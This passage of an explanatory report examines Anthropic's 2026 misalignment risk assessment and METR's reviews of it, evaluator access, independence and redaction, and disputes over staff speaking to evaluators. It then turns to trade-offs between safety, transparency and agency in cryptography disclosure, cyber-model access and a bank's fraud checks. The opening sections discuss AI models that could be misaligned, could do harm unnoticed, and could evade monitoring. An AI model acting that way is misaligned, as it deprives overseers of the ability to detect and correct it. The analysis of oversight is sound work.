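The review of October 2026 concerns a harder question, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. In plain terms, they are:

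1. The models are unlikely to be good at doing harmful things unnoticed.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. It is very unlikely that the models have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has found.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some situations could exist undiscovered, but the expected harm from it is low.
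5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the important ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Claim 6 is notably weak. If a model were misaligned everywhere and nobody knew, Anthropic would expect its safeguards to help but would not count on them. The argument therefore depends heavily on claims 1 and 3. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this review is not independent because Claude was the model being assessed.

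*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

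They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

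Doubt about whether the methods would detect a problem is a serious criticism, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Anthropic's tests then give a reassuring result, as they would 95% of the time if the risk were low. If they would also give one 80% of the time when the risk was high, the reader's estimate should fall only from 10% to about 8.6%:

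0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086

If the tests would miss a real problem only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 2.3%. These numbers are invented, but the same clean result can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how often the tests would miss a real problem. The developer can estimate that rate by planting problems and seeing whether its staff find them.

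Agreement that rests on a model being too weak to cause a catastrophe in July also gives little reassurance about its successor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The faster the models improve, the sooner Anthropic will need the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate.

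### More access, more redaction

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR published the misalignment review, Anthropic announced new terms for METR. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's, and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The reviewers of the misalignment section had started under the old terms and did not have this access.

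Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that when Anthropic can't publish safety information, because it would help people misuse the models or is commercially sensitive, outsiders can at least hear from someone who has seen it.

In its first high-access assessment, published in November, METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

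The public therefore knows much more than if METR had left gaps. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who can't see the evidence can't choose between them, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

Evaluators with access did disagree with Anthropic on some points. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and they thought the company's report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

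An evaluator can also check a company's reasons for redacting a report. In an earlier review of a report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and considered whether the company's stated reasons were accurate. Without such a check, a company could withhold anything embarrassing by calling it "commercially sensitive".

### Is METR independent enough?

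In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

The first objection draws on METR's own disclosures. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. METR also states on its website that the companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models. An evaluator needs access to the models it evaluates, but METR also uses the donated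 access and tokens for its other research and engineering. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include independence from the company they evaluate.

METR's published work is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. METR called its host's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, then suggested in November that the company might have crossed a threshold. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish those findings. Friendship could still affect which questions an evaluator asks, and readers would not see that in the results.

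Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank regulator can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR can only report what it finds, and only while its agreement with Anthropic lasts. Even so, an evaluator with good access is useful to a regulator that has powers but lacks technical staff. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which would make it a little harder to replace a critical evaluator with a friendly one unnoticed.

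Access and independence do not guarantee good tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. If other evaluators can repeat a test, readers don't have to rely entirely on the first evaluator's judgement.

### Can staff speak to evaluators?

Evaluators learn a lot from talking to engineers, who can mention facts that the company's chosen documents may leave out, such as that a monitor was switched off in March. So it matters a great deal whether engineers feel safe sharing them.

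In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said on 9 October that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

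The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had carefully removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

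Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. The two accounts may be partly compatible. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something they shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

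The researchers' letter also raised a concern that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was entirely justified. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to her colleagues' dismissal may avoid all such conversations, and METR would then learn less from its next investigation even if nobody refused its requests.

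Whistleblower laws may not help much here, because they mainly protect people who report wrongdoing, and an engineer who answers an evaluator's routine question is not reporting any. The company and the evaluator could instead agree in writing on which subjects staff may discuss freely. The company could also bind the evaluator to confidentiality and let staff ask for a ruling when they are unsure whether they may share something. If the company later disciplined someone over contact with the evaluator, it could be required to tell the evaluator and give its reasons. The invented bank could adopt the same rules for loan officers who speak to its auditors.

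### What an outsider should ask for

A bank that is choosing a loan system can put the following questions to the developer before it signs. Its customers, journalists and consumer groups have less power, but they can put most of the same questions to the bank:

- Which version of the system does the evidence cover, and what has changed since?
- What did the assessor test: the software, the organisation's procedures or only its documents?
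- Who chose the assessor, who paid, and what else does the assessor receive from the company?
- Which records could the assessor see, and could it speak to staff without a manager present?
- Could the company veto or edit the findings? Did it remove anything, and did the conclusions depend on what it removed?
- How often would these tests have missed a serious problem, and how does the assessor know?
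- What did the assessor criticise, and what has the company done about it?

Few organisations will answer all of these questions in public. For example, a developer may reasonably refuse to give the bank its full test report if the report would help people deceive the system. The bank can then ask the developer to show the report to an expert the bank chooses. The expert would sign a confidentiality agreement and tell the bank whether anything in the report should change its decision.

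## What should an organisation do when safety, transparency and human agency conflict?

Safety, transparency and human agency support one another more often than they conflict. A loan applicant cannot dispute a wrong salary figure until the bank shows it to her, and a loan officer needs to know the basis for a recommendation before she can sensibly override it. Transparency also makes safety easier to assess. NIST points out that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is, especially as it changes. People who can object also make a system safer by reporting errors that the bank's tests missed.

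Safety, transparency and human agency conflict when the same information or ability is useful to people with opposite aims, or when people get more information than they can use.

### Transparency against safety: the cryptography announcement

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not affect NIST's new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

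The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

A good argument for this is that organisations can take years to replace their cryptography, while an attacker who learned a working method could use it at once. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that also protects government communications, had warned three days earlier that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The remedy is to move to the new standards, which an organisation can do without knowing what the weaknesses are.

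Anthropic had been more open about findings that put no working system at risk. In July it published details of two attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected systems in use at the time, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. It had first shared those results with outside cryptographers and the government, Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). Publication let independent cryptographers check the work, and they concluded that the attack wasn't practical. They cannot check the December findings in the same way.

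Withholding the details also caused confusion. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his company had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that he could not yet give all the details.

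Specialists had to interpret the NSA's wording themselves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less confident, because the NSA's older guidance had already recommended the alternatives that Valsorda took as a clue. Hurst added that people could know what to do without settling the question.

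Others guessed more wildly. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and quotes a US official reassuring people that they did not need to hoard food.

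There is a stronger case for withholding the methods than for withholding the algorithms' names. A bank's engineers have little use for the details of an attack, but if the bank has hundreds of systems to convert, they would like to know which are most exposed. Naming the algorithms would also tell attackers where to look, so the companies may still have been right. But withholding the names gives less protection as outsiders guess them. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) observed that by 5 December the rumours had gone from vague to specific within days. The companies did not say when, or under what conditions, they would release the rest.

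Outsiders also have to take the reassurance partly on trust, as they do with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's reports. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and saw no immediate threat. Their assessment is better than the companies' word alone, but the public cannot see the officials' evidence either.

### Safety against agency: access for verified users

A programmer looking for flaws in her own company's software and a criminal planning to break into it may send an AI model the same request. If the developer makes the model refuse, the programmer loses a useful tool, but a model that helps her will also help the criminal.

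OpenAI addresses this conflict by checking who is asking. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme, launched in February 2026, that combined safeguards for all users with a trial of wider access for trusted defenders. In April OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can help analyse a program without its source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the change as a move from restricting what models do towards verifying who gets access, with monitoring as a further safeguard.

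OpenAI set narrower access for a more capable model. In September it said its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The company planned a broad release but limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get them.

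Verification preserves more choice than refusing everyone, but it shuts out honest people who cannot pass the checks. Suppose 10,000 people apply, including 100 attackers, and the checks reject 90% of the attackers and 10% of the rest. The developer keeps out 90 attackers and 990 honest applicants, or 11 honest people for every attacker. That may be justified if one attacker could shut down a hospital, but not if the model adds little to what attackers can already do.

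Such checks probably do not reject honest people at random. A volunteer who maintains free software has no employer to vouch for her, though millions of people may depend on her code. People who pass give up some privacy, because the company knows who they are and monitors their use. The company cannot drop the monitoring, because a verified person can still misuse the model or lose control of her account.

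OpenAI also has a commercial interest in whom it admits. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and large companies can pay more than volunteers. A developer could address this concern by publishing its admission criteria, giving rejected applicants a reason and letting them appeal to someone outside the sales department.

### Transparency against agency: notices nobody reads

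Every notice takes some attention, and people who see too many stop reading them. Many visitors to European websites, for example, dismiss cookie banners with whichever button is quickest. Approval requests from AI agents have a similar effect. In one experiment, Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command the more requests they had seen. This is only indirect evidence about notices that require no decision, because the experiment tested requests for permission.

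Suppose the bank's assistant ends every answer with "This answer was generated by AI and may contain errors." A customer asks twenty questions and gets nineteen correct answers and one that understates the charge for repaying her loan early. The warning is accurate each time, but it gives her no way to tell which answer to check.

The bank could instead tell her at the start that she is dealing with AI, and save warnings for answers that could cost her money. It could also show the repayment charge with a link to the figure in her contract. NIST recommends fitting information to people's roles and knowledge, and encourages developers to work with deployers to test different transparency tools. The bank could try both designs on a few hundred customers and count how many notice a wrong charge planted by the testers.

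An organisation can abuse this argument by using "customers don't read it" as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. When the bank removes a notice from the main screen, it should keep the full information where anyone can find it. It must keep any notice the law requires, even if few people read it.

### What the official guidance says

The EU's expert group expected its principles to conflict. For example, facial recognition can reduce crime but limit privacy and individual liberty. According to *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a summary of the group's guidelines by the think tank cep, organisations should acknowledge such trade-offs and resolve them through "reasoned reflection", but may not balance human dignity against other rights. The group also accepted that some conflicts might have no ethically acceptable compromise. On this view, the bank could not publish the names of everyone its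 system suspects of fraud, even if doing so deterred fraudsters.

NIST says that techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, and that this can affect fairness. The bank has few records of self-employed borrowers, so blurring those records to protect privacy might make its recommendations for self-employed people even worse.

Neither text explains how to choose. NIST admits that analysing trade-offs can show how large they are, but that such analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". It says the answer depends on the values at stake, and that organisations should reach it transparently and be able to justify it. Two banks could follow this advice and make opposite decisions on the same facts.

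Klöver and Fanta criticised the removal of "red lines" from the EU guidelines. Those red lines would have settled some conflicts in advance. The final text kept at least one absolute rule, the one on dignity. But dignity is abstract, and an inspector could enforce a list of forbidden uses much more easily.

Both texts can be defended because no single formula could set the right balance for a bank, a hospital and a police force. An organisation has to supply the values itself, but it can use the guidance to make the decision in a way that opens those values to challenge.

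### A procedure for deciding

These six steps combine the advice of NIST and the expert group with lessons from the cases above:

1. Fix what may not be traded. The organisation lists the legal rights, the basic standards of decent treatment and the limits on serious harm that every option must respect. It does this before comparing options, or it may be tempted to leave out whatever its favourite option would breach.
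2. Look for a design that removes the conflict. NIST suggests considering partly automated or manual alternatives, and keeping a record of past designs that failed.
3. Name who decides. One person should answer for the decision, after hearing from several departments, independent experts and the communities affected.
4. Record the reasons and what was given up. NIST asks organisations to document "residual" risks, those that remain after they have done what they intend to do, and to tell the organisations that buy or use the system about them.
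5. Let those affected object, both to the decision in their own case and to the general rule.
6. Set a review date. NIST notes that trade-offs may need regular reassessment, and secrets can lose their value quickly.

### The bank's fraud check

Suppose the invented bank uses a second AI system to look for fraud in loan applications. It checks payslips for forgery and looks for applications that came from the same phone or computer. When the system flags an application, the bank refuses it unless the applicant can clear up the doubt.

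Exact reasons would help honest applicants. Three family members who applied on one tablet could easily explain this if they knew it was the problem. But a fraudster given the same reason would use a different device next time.

Suppose 400 of the bank's 40,000 applications a year are fraudulent. The system flags 300 of these, along with 200 honest ones. The table shows what might happen under three kinds of refusal letter.

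| What the letter contains | Honest applicants who clear their names (of 200) | Frauds caught the following year (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 40 | 300 |
| The exact signal, such as the shared device | 160 | 200 |
| What the applicant needs to prove, and how | 150 | 290 |

**Limits on trade-offs.** The bank decides that it must tell every flagged applicant that there is a problem and let her reach someone who can clear her. Nobody may treat a flag as proof of a crime, and the system may not use nationality as a signal, as the Dutch tax authority's system did. Whatever the savings, the bank therefore cannot send the letter that gives no reason.

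The law also limits the bank's choice about what to disclose. If the refusal counts as a solely automated decision, the bank cannot decide on its own to keep its signals secret. But EU anti-money-laundering law generally forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported her to the authorities.

The third letter removes most of the conflict by telling the applicant what she has to prove, but not how the bank became suspicious. For a doubtful payslip, it might read: "We could not confirm your income for March. Your employer can confirm it to us directly, or you can show us the salary payments in your bank account." For the shared tablet, the bank could ask each family member to confirm her identity at a branch or by video call. An honest person can usually do these things, but they are much harder for a fraudster with an invented job or a stolen identity.

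Moving from the third letter to the exact signal would clear 10 more honest applicants a year but let through 90 more frauds. If the average fraud costs €8,000, that comes to €720,000 a year, or €72,000 for each extra person cleared. Moving from no reason to the third letter would clear 110 more people and let through 10 more frauds, at a cost of about €730 for each extra person cleared.

The bank would have to test these figures. It could send different letters to randomly chosen applicants and count how many honest people clear their names. This trial would not measure how fraudsters adapt, because a fraudster who gets an exact reason can pass it on to others who received a vaguer letter. To measure that, the bank could ask specialists to play the fraudster, give them each kind of letter, and see how often their next attempt succeeds.

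The bank's chief risk officer signs the decision after hearing from the fraud department, the complaints department, a consumer adviser and someone the system once flagged by mistake. The head of the fraud department would be a poor choice because the bank judges that department by its losses, which don't include wrongly refused applicants. The complaints department has the opposite bias.

Under the third letter, about 50 honest applicants a year still fail to clear their names. Some may have no employer who can confirm their income, and others may give up. None of them can check for themselves whether the signal was mistaken. The record should include these harms as well as the frauds prevented, and the bank should publish a version that leaves out the signals.

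The organisation could make up for some of this by showing a reviewer outside the fraud department the exact signals in every disputed case. The applicant would then have someone in the organisation who can recognise that a shared tablet belongs to a family. This works only if the reviewer can overrule the fraud department and does so when the evidence supports it.

An applicant can dispute her own refusal with the reviewer, but she also needs a way to object to the rule itself. For example, a self-employed cleaner may accept that the bank must check her income but point out that she has no employer to confirm it. If several people raise this, the bank can add tax returns to the list of accepted evidence, which would help everyone in that position without revealing a signal.

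**When to look again.** The chief risk officer sets a review for six months' time and lists three events that would bring it forward: a fall in the share of frauds caught, a group of applicants clearing their names much less often than others, and the discovery that fraudsters already know a signal, for example because they are discussing it online. Once fraudsters know a signal, keeping it secret would mainly disadvantage honest applicants, so the bank should start including it in its letters.
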